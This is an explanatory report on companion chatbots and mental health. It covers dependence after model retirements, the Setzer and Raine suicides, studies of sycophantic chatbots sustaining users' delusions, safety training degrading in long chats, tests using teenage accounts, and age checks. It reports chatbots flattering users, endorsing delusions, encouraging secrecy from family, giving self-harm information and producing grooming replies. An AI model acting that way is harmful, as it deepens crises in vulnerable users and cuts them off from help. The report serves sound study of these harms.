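When few posts express a feeling, a percentage change in the odds is nearly the same as a percentage change in the share of posts that express it. If 10 posts in 1,000 had expressed loneliness, a 35% increase would raise that number to between 13 and 14. Several of the intervals include zero, so those effects are uncertain. The extra loneliness where companies gave no help also faded, and at the estimated rate it would have disappeared after about ten days.

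The size of the technical change mattered less than what it interrupted. The researchers counted Replika's removal of a single feature as an interruption. They did not count OpenAI's sycophantic update, which changed GPT-4o's manner for everyone, because users could still talk to the same model.

These results measure distress in forum posts, which may not reflect how users felt overall. After an unpopular change, upset people may post more and contented ones less, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody felt worse. The researchers also included most changes only if there was a record of users complaining, so the average probably overstates the effect of a routine update. With 19 cases and four overlapping questions, it is hard to separate the effect of practical help from the effects of other differences between the companies that offered it and those that didn't.

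### Keeping or removing a model that people depend on

A company that discovers its model fosters dependence can harm people whether it keeps the model or removes it. If it keeps the model, existing users may become more dependent and new users may become dependent too. If it removes the model, the people who rely on it most are likely to suffer most. China's rules prohibited companies from encouraging emotional dependence, and the shutdowns that coincided with them hurt people who were already attached.

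One compromise is to close the model to new users and let existing users keep it for a while. Suppose 100,000 people depend on a model and 10% of them stop depending on it each month. After a year, about 28,000 would still be dependent. If the model stayed open and another 5,000 people became dependent each month, the number would be about 64,000. OpenAI's return of GPT-4o to paying customers was closer to keeping the model open, since anyone could subscribe.

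The compromise works only if people become less dependent while they still have the chatbot. In the trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, attachment grew over four weeks, though perhaps partly because the trial was about to end. If nobody recovers during the extra time, the delay only postpones the loss while the company collects more subscription fees. It would still help if people used the time to prepare.

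### Notice, export and gradual change

Advance notice has the most direct evidence behind it. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, people who knew that an immersive conversation with an AI was about to end felt less loss than people whose conversation stopped suddenly. More attached people benefited most. But the end of an experimental conversation is a much smaller loss than the end of a two-year relationship. Users of Soulmate, a companion app, had about a week's notice before it shut down, and many still described the loss as a death.

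In the Reddit study, poor communication made no clear difference on the day of a change, but signs of depression rose faster afterward where companies had explained little. The study used a single date for each change, so it could have missed some of the distress if people started grieving when they heard the announcement.

Exporting chats and memories lets users keep a record and may help them rebuild a companion elsewhere. Inflection offered exports to users of its chatbot Pi when it turned to business customers. But an export doesn't include the model, so another chatbot may know the same facts but respond in a different voice. The Reddit study grouped export with refunds, farewell conversations and continued access to the old version, so it can't show whether export helps on its own.

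Gradual change seems to be untested. A company could make a companion slightly less intense each week, or encourage shorter conversations, so that users had time to turn to other people. But the woman who missed Alaric's poems thought he had lost interest in her, and a slow, unexplained change might make many other users feel rejected too. A company retiring a model could test the gradual approach by explaining the plan to all users, randomly assigning some to a gradual change and others to a fixed end date, and following both groups for several months.

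## Suicide, self-harm and delusions

A trial with a thousand participants would probably miss a harm that affects one user in 50,000. The small average effects found in trials therefore don't rule out severe harm to a few people. Most of the evidence about such cases comes from lawsuits, patients' records and donated conversations. This evidence often shows exactly what a chatbot wrote, but rarely whether the person would have come to harm without the chatbot.

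### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. His mother's lawsuit alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, which had sexual conversations with him while he withdrew from the people around him. It also alleged that he told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, and that its last messages continued the romance instead of addressing the danger. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury ruled on these claims.

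Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Adam Raine, a teenager from California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began talking to it about suicide the following March. ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. Shortly before he died in April 2025, aged 16, it gave him information about a method. His parents sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, saying that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years earlier.

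Both accounts of the messages could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend help many times and still give a dangerous reply. It is harder to tell what difference the replies made, because a transcript can't show what Raine would have done with a more cautious chatbot or none.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Such cases reach journalists because something went badly wrong. Chung et al. (2026) reviewed media reports of psychiatric harm linked to chatbots and found that they focused on severe outcomes, particularly suicides of young people. The review covered 71 articles about only 36 cases, according to Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, so several articles often described the same person.

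### How agreement could sustain a delusion

A delusion is a fixed belief held despite clear evidence against it. Delusions are a common symptom of psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality. The press often calls cases involving chatbots "AI psychosis". This is not a diagnosis, and some of the people affected have delusions without other psychotic symptoms.

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose that users and chatbots can draw each other into a false belief. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. Suppose a man suspects that he has found a flaw in modern physics. The chatbot calls the idea profound, he becomes more confident and develops it further, and the chatbot praises the new version too.

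*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, so the evidence is mostly about a large company's general assistant. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked samples by hand.

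More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romantic messages may have prolonged the conversations, or people may have become romantic in conversations they already wanted to continue.

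*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed a nearly identical set of messages to estimate who was sustaining the delusions. In its statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with each reply. The table shows the strength of this influence in log-odds, where a value of 0.69 doubles the odds that a message endorses a delusion and 1.09 roughly triples them.

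| Influence | Initial strength | Replies until it halves | Average over the conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but only about 5% of that effect remained two replies later. Over a whole conversation, the chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect. This fits how language models work, since they continue a text that includes everything they have already written. Once a chatbot has told a user that he has overturned physics, the most natural continuation is to keep saying so. Reducing flattery may therefore not be enough unless the model can also abandon a claim it has already made.

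These estimates describe the order of messages, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that order doesn't prove cause. A user who had stopped sleeping might write more delusional messages whatever the chatbot said. All 19 people had experienced severe episodes, so the study doesn't compare them with users who received similar replies and ignored them. Human raters also disagreed with the software about a third of the time when it marked a user's message as delusional.

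The transcripts show that chatbots repeatedly endorsed delusions. It is reasonable to infer that their agreement deepened the users' beliefs, but the transcripts don't prove it. In the experiments on quarrels, sycophantic replies made people more certain they were in the right, but feeling wronged by a friend is very different from having a delusion.

### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to suicidal thoughts with sympathy and direct people to help, such as the 988 crisis line in the US or Samaritans in the UK. After the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

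Even a constant error rate would make long conversations riskier. If a chatbot responds safely to 99% of messages about suicide, and each reply is independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply to 50 such messages is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The findings on delusions suggest that replies aren't independent, and that one unsafe reply could make another more likely.

In the donated conversations, participants expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages, which the researchers checked by hand. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of these messages, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after about 10%. These rates come from a few people who had been harmed, one of whom died by suicide, so they are weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

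OpenAI has since reported improvements, saying in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. That month, psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems but still unable to detect harmful patterns over a long exchange.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported in May that an update had improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. A score already above 95% couldn't rise by half, so the May test must have been different or harder. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, so the improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

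The weakening of safeguards is the best-supported of the proposed mechanisms for severe harm, because OpenAI, which has access to the conversations, has confirmed it. But OpenAI hasn't said how often it happens in ordinary use, and nobody outside the company can work that out from these tests.

### Secrecy and shared stories

A chatbot could also do harm by keeping a crisis hidden from people who might help. In Raine's case, the reported messages discouraged him from confiding in his family. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man in treatment for a first episode of psychosis. Six weeks after he began medication, he had improved little, and his parents noticed he was increasingly secretive. He was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

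Psychosis can make people suspicious and withdrawn, so his secrecy may have come from the illness. Shame and fear of worrying others also lead many suicidal people to hide their thoughts from their families. There is evidence that chatbots have sometimes encouraged secrecy, but no evidence of how often this prevented someone from getting help.

A persona creates a different danger, because a model playing a character tends to continue whatever story the user is telling. One of Moore and colleagues' participants began writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. Another believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill its staff. The chatbot suggested trying to bring her back before taking revenge.

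Users may also act on a story in the real world. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes Micky Small, a 54-year-old ChatGPT user in Los Angeles who went to the beach one evening for a date with a writer called Aven, but nobody came.

The transcripts show chatbots joining in such stories, but that the stories caused the delusions is again an inference. There is better evidence for a related weakness. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) cites tests with simulated users in which models were more likely to sustain a delusion when the user only hinted at it. Role-play gives users many ways to hint. Blocking every dark line would ruin ordinary fiction, but a filter that treats everything in a role-play as fiction could miss a real crisis.

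### Evidence from patients' records

Psychiatric records include people who never contacted a journalist or support group. Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for mentions of chatbots. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they found mentions for 126 patients and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. Chatbot use seemed to have worsened delusions in 11 cases and suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or for company.

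A larger American study appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients after seeing more people with delusions involving AI (Psychiatric News, *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). They judged that a chatbot had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients, or 0.013% (Jason Lee, *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, 2026, a Korean summary of the study). The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing distorted beliefs in 18 of these patients, and to have triggered symptoms in only three who previously had none.

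Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of 17 patients who used chatbots in ordinary ways. Someone in a first episode may be easier to persuade because nobody has yet told them they are ill. But clinicians may also ask new patients more about their daily lives, and the numbers are small.

The two studies give similar rates for delusions or psychotic symptoms, about 0.02% of patients in Denmark and 0.013% at Vanderbilt. Neither rate is the risk to a chatbot user. The totals include patients who never used a chatbot, and staff didn't routinely ask about chatbot use, so both studies probably missed cases. If only one case in ten reached the notes, the Vanderbilt rate would be 0.13%. Some of the patients they counted might also have deteriorated without a chatbot.

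*AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary by the psychologists Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson, points out that people with delusions have long believed that radio or television was sending them personal messages. On this view, chatbots may sometimes change what a delusion is about without causing it. But unlike a television, a chatbot can answer questions and praise the user's theory, and Carlbring and Andersson also consider sycophancy hazardous. The records suggest that chatbots mostly worsen existing illness and only rarely seem to start it.

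### What OpenAI's estimates count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users showed possible signs of a crisis in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to 1.2 million people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
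| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the total is lower than the sum of the three. OpenAI's May 2026 update gave no new estimates. If the share of users with signs of suicidal planning had stayed the same while ChatGPT grew to 900 million weekly users, that would have been 1.35 million people.

These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Suicidal thoughts are common, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people who have them. In 2023 the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health found that about 5% of adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year and 1.4% had made a plan. If ChatGPT's 800 million users were similar, about 40 million of them would seriously consider suicide in a year and about 11 million would make a plan.

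OpenAI's weekly figure could then arise even if ChatGPT made nobody worse. If each of the 11.2 million people mentioned their plan to ChatGPT in five or six weeks of the year, about 1.2 million would do so in an average week (11.2 million × 5.6 ÷ 52). The comparison is rough, because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and many people would never tell a chatbot about a plan. It shows that OpenAI's figure isn't surprisingly high, but the comparison can't rule out harm.

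The estimates are also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The software could also miss people who described their plans indirectly. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

To estimate harm, researchers would first need to know how many of these people received a dangerous reply. OpenAI said an update had reduced inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use, but it didn't say how many remained. If 1% of the 1.2 million still received one each week, 12,000 people would be affected. That count still wouldn't measure harm, because some people would have ignored the reply and others might have come to harm without it.

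### The paper behind the October 2026 headlines

*Tool or Companion?* synthesizes earlier research and presents no new data. It describes the risk as chatbots amplifying existing vulnerabilities rather than directly causing mental illness. In October 2026 the paper received attention for much stronger claims. The headline of Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, included the claim that chatbots "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms".

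The article quotes a passage about "severe negative outcomes", including self-harm and suicidal acts. As evidence, Maurich Novelli and colleagues cite the farewell experiments, the one-time survey of Character.AI users and a test of how models respond to psychiatric symptoms. None of these measured whether chatbots lead to suicidal acts. The paper is more useful for separating mechanisms supported by evidence from its own hypotheses, one of which is that people who regularly use a chatbot to calm themselves may find it harder to calm down with other people.

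### People whom chatbots may have helped

Some users say a chatbot kept them alive. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (3%) reported that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. They may well be right, and their accounts deserve as much attention as those of people who say a chatbot harmed them.

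The 3% figure, however, is weak evidence of how often Replika prevents suicide. Participants had used the app for at least a month, so the survey would have missed people who quickly gave up on it. It had no comparison group, and suicidal thoughts often pass without help from an app. It also couldn't include anyone who had died. News reports have the opposite bias, because journalists have no story to investigate when a suicide doesn't happen. The survey also took place before Replika's later changes and provides little evidence about ChatGPT or Ani.

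The evidence is stronger for chatbots that specialists design as treatment. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with such a chatbot than people on a waiting list. That comparison is relevant to anyone who can't afford a therapist or faces months without one. But a chatbot designed to treat symptoms is a very different product from one instructed to act jealous.

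People without other support may also be harmed most by a clumsy safeguard. Maurich Novelli and colleagues quote a user who felt that when a chatbot rejected a strong emotion, "you lost your last chance to talk to people". A chatbot that gives a phone number and ends the conversation may protect its maker but leave the user alone. One that keeps talking without encouraging self-harm could do more good, as long as its safeguards keep working.

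### Data that would settle the causal question

Researchers can't ethically assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that encourages their delusions. But a company could keep its current safeguards for every user and add stronger ones for a randomly chosen group. For instance, when a user showed signs of a delusion, the stronger version might replace the full conversation with a short neutral summary, so that the model no longer continued its own earlier claims. If the group with stronger safeguards had fewer crises, that would be good evidence that the current design contributes to them.

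Such a trial would need roughly 11 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in suicides, because about 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Only a large company could run a trial that size. Emergency visits and hospital admissions are more common, so a smaller trial could detect a change in them.

OpenAI would also have to learn what happened to users after their conversations ended. With users' consent, independent researchers could link chat records to medical records, and to death records where the law allows. OpenAI can't learn this from its classifiers alone, because a user who stops mentioning suicide may have recovered, left the service or died.

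Past changes to chatbots could provide quicker evidence. If a company released a model to some regions or randomly chosen users first, researchers could compare crises in the two groups before everyone else got it. OpenAI probably withdrew its sycophantic April 2025 update too quickly for researchers to learn much about psychosis from it, but the company had already A/B tested that version on some users. If OpenAI kept the records and those users consented, researchers could check whether they fared worse than the comparison group.

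## Children and teenagers

Most of the wellbeing studies described so far recruited adults, although the deaths of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, did much to bring companion chatbots to public attention. Estimates of the share of minors who talk to chatbots for company range from under a tenth to nearly three-quarters, depending on what counts as a companion.

### How many minors use companions, and for what

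The highest and most quoted figure for teenagers' use of AI companions comes from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports that 72% had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month. The survey described companions as "digital friends or characters" and included ChatGPT or Claude when used as a companion, but not when used for homework help. A teenager who jokes with ChatGPT between maths problems could reasonably have answered yes or no.

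Some respondents probably interpreted the question too broadly. A few months later, the Pew Research Center found that only 64% of Americans of the same age used any chatbot (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). Klein (2025) reported in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot* that Michael Robb himself wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots.

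Surveys that ask narrower questions find lower rates of use. Pew asked teenagers what they used chatbots for. *Talking to machines*, from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, counted companions separately from general assistants. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) asked about particular uses of AI.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | US, aged 13–17 | Ever used a companion, or an assistant as one | 72% |
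| Robb and Mann | US, aged 13–17 | Uses companions for social interaction or relationships | 33% |
| Common Sense Media | US, aged 9–17 | Has discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 32% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, aged 13–17 | Has had casual conversations with a chatbot | 16% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, aged 13–17 | Has got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| eSafety Commissioner | Australia, aged 10–17 | Ever used a companion, as distinct from an assistant | 8% |

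The 32% is a share of all children, and is equivalent to 37% of the 86% who used AI. In Australia, 78% of children had used an assistant, and 54% had used an assistant or companion for personal or social reasons, according to MLex's *Australian children turn to AI for personal, social reasons, report shows* (2026). "Personal or social" is broad, but most of this use must have involved general assistants, since so few children had used a companion. American teenagers also mostly use the large companies' products. Pew found that 59% had used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI and 9% Character.AI (Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*).

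Another widely quoted figure includes students who don't use AI companions themselves but have a friend who does. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a survey of 1,030 American high-school students for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, found that 42% said they "or a friend" had used AI as a friend or companion, and 19% said the same of a romantic relationship. If each student knew the habits of five friends, and 9% of students used AI this way, the chance of at least one user in a group of six would be 1 − 0.91⁶, or about 43%. Friends tend to have similar habits, so the true share of users is probably higher than 9%, but it could be far below 42%.

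Teenagers who use companions do so mostly for entertainment (30%) or out of curiosity about the technology (28%), according to Robb and Mann. Four in five of these users spend more time with friends than with a companion. The reported finding that a third of teenagers find AI conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends is weaker than it sounds, because the underlying figure of 31% includes answers from people who had never used a companion.

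A smaller group relies on chatbots more heavily. About 6% of companion users, or roughly 4% of all the teenagers surveyed, spend more time with a companion than with friends. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a British study by Internet Matters, included a survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17. In that survey, 12% of chatbot users said they talked to one because they had nobody else to speak to. The share was 23% among children with special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help.

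Lonelier children also use AI more. Common Sense Media found that 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students* reported that about one in five had used chatbots for emotional support. Serious emotional difficulties were 26% more common among those students, even after the researchers accounted for loneliness (University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*). As in the surveys of adults, it is unclear whether the AI use or the distress came first.

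### Why age might matter

Teenagers are still developing self-control, and being with friends can weaken it. In a 2005 experiment by Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg, teenagers took more risks in a driving game when friends were with them, while adults over 24 hardly changed. A chatbot that encourages a bad idea might have a similar effect on a 14-year-old, but the experiment only tested friends in the same room, so it doesn't show whether software can influence teenagers in the same way.

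Adolescents also learn to handle relationships by having them. A companion that always takes their side gives them little practice at dealing with a friend who gets bored, disagrees or expects an apology. The experiments in which flattering replies made people less willing to apologise tested adults, and they don't show whether teenagers are more susceptible or whether the effect lasts.

A companion could also help a shy teenager practise social skills. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39% of companion users said they had practised social skills with a companion and then used them in real life, most often to start conversations. The survey relied on the teenagers' own reports and did not check whether their conversations had improved.

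The third concern is that children have less experience of telling simulated care from the real thing. In a 2012 study by Peter Kahn and colleagues, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden person. An adult then put the robot in a closet while it protested. Most of the children thought the robot had feelings and could be their friend, though the 15-year-olds were less likely to think so. This supports the idea that age matters, but a talking robot in a laboratory is very different from a text chatbot that a child uses every night.

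In 2025 Pilyoung Kim, Yun Xie and Sujin Yang tested something closer to a companion. They had 284 children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, read two versions of a chatbot conversation about an everyday social problem. In one, the chatbot spoke like a committed friend. In the other, it made clear that it was not human. The children preferred the friendly version more often than their parents did, and those who preferred it tended to have weaker relationships with family and friends. Because the children only read the conversations, the study did not measure how months of talking to such a chatbot would affect them.

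Much of the argument about how chatbots affect children's development therefore comes from research on friends, robots and adults. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, concludes that minors may be more susceptible to emotional harm from chatbots but that scientific evidence about minors is limited. It also notes that adults have suffered the same kinds of harm. The month-long trials in adults can't show how chatbots affect minors, because a design that has no average effect on adults could still affect 13-year-olds.

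### Tests with teenage accounts

Researchers can test safeguards without exposing children to harm by having an adult pose as a teenager. The adult opens an account with a teenager's age, sends messages a teenager might send and judges the replies.

In 2025 the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative tested Character.AI using accounts registered to children. Their researchers spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters and counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The most common category was grooming and sexual exploitation. The count shows that harmful replies were easy to find, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the characters and steered the conversations.

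The psychiatrist Andrew Clark used a more uniform test the same year. He posed as three troubled teenagers and put the same six harmful proposals to ten therapy and companion chatbots, including products from Character.AI, Replika and Nomi. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32%. Nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month. Because each chatbot received only six proposals, the study is better evidence of a widespread problem than of which product is safest.

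Fewer failure rates are available for the large companies. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent ChatGPT 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 20 times each, and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. It sent them through OpenAI's API for software developers, without a teenager's account, so the rate doesn't measure how well OpenAI's protections for known minors work. The group also got harmful replies in ChatGPT itself while posing as 13-year-olds.

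Common Sense Media tested Meta AI, Gemini and Grok, and reported examples and risk ratings rather than comparable percentages. In a 2025 test on a teenage account, Meta AI went along with a plan for a joint suicide. In September 2025, the organisation rated Gemini's versions for children and teenagers as high risk. The following winter, Grok gave unsafe replies even with its Kids Mode switched on. The tests show that safeguards failed, but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

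Internet Matters ran a test that was closer to ordinary use. Its researchers posed as a 15-year-old girl and a 12-year-old boy who claimed to be 14, and talked to ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI as each child daily for 17 days. A child counsellor helped with the prompts. The chatbots sometimes gave unclear or incomplete advice, which is a less dramatic failure but may affect more children.

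In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 17% of children who used chatbots said one had shown or told them something unsuitable for their age. Only a third of them had told a trusted adult about the most recent time it happened. Children may not recognise a harmful reply, so the survey could miss some of what the testers found.

### What companies changed for minors

Character.AI made the most drastic change, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then ended it by 25 November. They could still make stories and videos with its characters. The ban removed the type of conversation that had caused the most concern, but a teenager could evade it by passing as an adult or moving to another company's app.

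Such a ban depends on knowing users' ages. The Australian regulator examined Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi for July to September 2025 (eSafety Commissioner's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*). None had meaningful age checks, and they relied mainly on the age users gave at sign-up (eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety report shows AI companions are putting children at risk*). Character.AI introduced stronger checks after that period, along with its ban. Nobody has publicly shown how many minors stopped using companions because of the ban, or whether they felt better as a result.

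In January 2026, Meta suspended access to its AI characters for accounts with a teenager's birthday and for people its software flagged as probably under 18. They could still use the Meta AI assistant, so a teenager who had confided in a character could still confide in the assistant, though without the persona. Meta promised a new version of the characters with parental controls, but the protections it introduced over the following months applied to the assistant.

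Parents who turn on supervision can now see the topics their teenagers discussed with Meta AI in the past seven days, but not the conversations themselves, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*. Meta introduced this feature for the assistant inside its other apps in April and extended it to the separate Meta AI app in October. Parents can also choose a stricter setting that limits the subjects available.

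Showing parents only the topics of conversations protects the privacy of a teenager who asks about sexuality or a family argument, and who might stop asking if a parent could read every word. But a label such as "relationships" could describe either an ordinary break-up or a romance with the chatbot. Supervision also doesn't help families who don't set it up, and it doesn't cover conversations elsewhere. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 44% of children who used AI did so on a school computer or tablet.

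In July, Meta added a more urgent notice, which alerts the supervising parent and provides links to support if a teenager's chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm (Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). The alerts began in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. Meta said it would initially err on the side of caution, which means accepting more false alarms to miss fewer children at risk. It also added human review (Mangalam (2026), in *Meta AI will bring parents into the loop when teens mention self-harm*). OpenAI has offered similar alerts since September 2025 to parents who link their account to their child's.

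Alerting a parent who doesn't know their child is in danger could save the child's life. It could also make things worse for a child whose distress comes from violence at home, or lead a teenager to hide suicidal thoughts from the chatbot as well as from the family. The number of alerts doesn't show which effect is larger. Releasing the feature to some users before others could help show this, but no results from such a release are public for either company.

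### Estimating a user's age

Companies can ask users for their birthday, estimate their age or verify it with an identity document. Users can easily enter a false birthday. Estimation relies on clues such as what people write, when they are active or how their face looks. OpenAI began predicting ages in ChatGPT in January 2026. Adults it mistakes for minors can correct the error with a selfie or identity document.

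The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one stage classified about 12% of minors as adults. If 100 of every 1,000 users were under 18, and the system also mistook 3% of adults for minors, it would give 12 minors the adult version and restrict 27 adults. With 900 million weekly users, about 24 million adults would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions. OpenAI could catch more minors by restricting everyone whose age was in doubt, but it would then have to ask more adults for proof.

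Asking users to prove their age with an identity document creates a privacy risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. A leak from a companion service could be worse if it connected someone's name to sexual conversations or messages about suicide. A company can reduce the risk by having a separate firm check the document, confirm only that the user is over 18 and delete the image, but users have to trust both companies to follow this process.

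### No companions for minors, or safer ones?

Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions. Public Citizen reports that the American Psychological Association and the Jed Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, also advise against teenage use. A strong argument for this position is that most teenagers would lose little, because they mainly use companions for fun and spend more time with friends than with chatbots. The harms are rare but can be irreversible. Parents can also understand and enforce a simple age limit more easily than they can judge a chatbot's design.

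Those who would rather make chatbots safer than remove them worry about the minority of young people who would lose more from removal. The Jed Foundation and the research firm Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24 and found that 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Of these, 65% said they turned to it because they had nobody they trusted to confide in, and removing the chatbot wouldn't give them such a person. Internet Matters asks companies to build age-appropriate chatbots for children, with parental controls and referrals to trusted help, and wants effective age checks on products not meant for children.

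The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Robb and Mann say their recommendation should stand only until companies have reliable age checks and have removed manipulative design. They also encourage features that help teenagers practise conversations with people. The disagreement over general assistants is harder to resolve. A ban on companion products would have directly affected only 8% of the Australian children surveyed, while a ban on every chatbot that can discuss feelings would also take away a tool they use for homework.

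JCOTS argues that lawmakers shouldn't treat companions and other chatbots as separate categories, because the risks come from the technology and its design. It recommends protections against extreme harm for users of all ages. For example, a rule against chatbots pressuring users to stay would protect a 15-year-old who had lied about their age, without requiring anyone to show identification.

Adults may reasonably want some things that children shouldn't have, and a rule for everyone would take those things away from adults. Sexual role-play is the clearest example. Barring minors from it deprives them of little, so an age limit can be justified without waiting for long-term studies. The case for stopping a 16-year-old from telling ChatGPT about a bad day is much weaker, particularly if the chatbot encourages them to talk to someone they know.

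## Product changes meant to protect users

Some protections apply to everyone, so the company doesn't need to know a user's age. It can interrupt long chats, remind people that they are talking to software, pass a distressed user to a more careful model, or train a chatbot to discourage dependence. Companies have published much more about how such measures change a chatbot's replies than about how they affect users' lives.

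### Break reminders and deliberate friction

Since August 2025, ChatGPT has interrupted long sessions with a pop-up reading "is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows the pop-up but gives no evidence that it leads people to stop. The pop-up costs the company little, because users can dismiss it with one tap and shorter chats with flat-fee subscribers use less computing power. A service that depends on advertising would lose a few ad views.

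The reminder may also reach the wrong people. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that dependence was related to how often people turned to a chatbot but not to how long their sessions lasted. Someone who opens ChatGPT for three minutes 20 times a day may never see the reminder, while a student who spends two hours on an essay probably will. Because the study relied on self-reports, it is a reason to test reminders based on frequency but doesn't show that they would work.

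Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding in steps to recurring patterns rather than to a single message. An app could first show users how often they had opened it that week, and suggest a limit only if the pattern continued.

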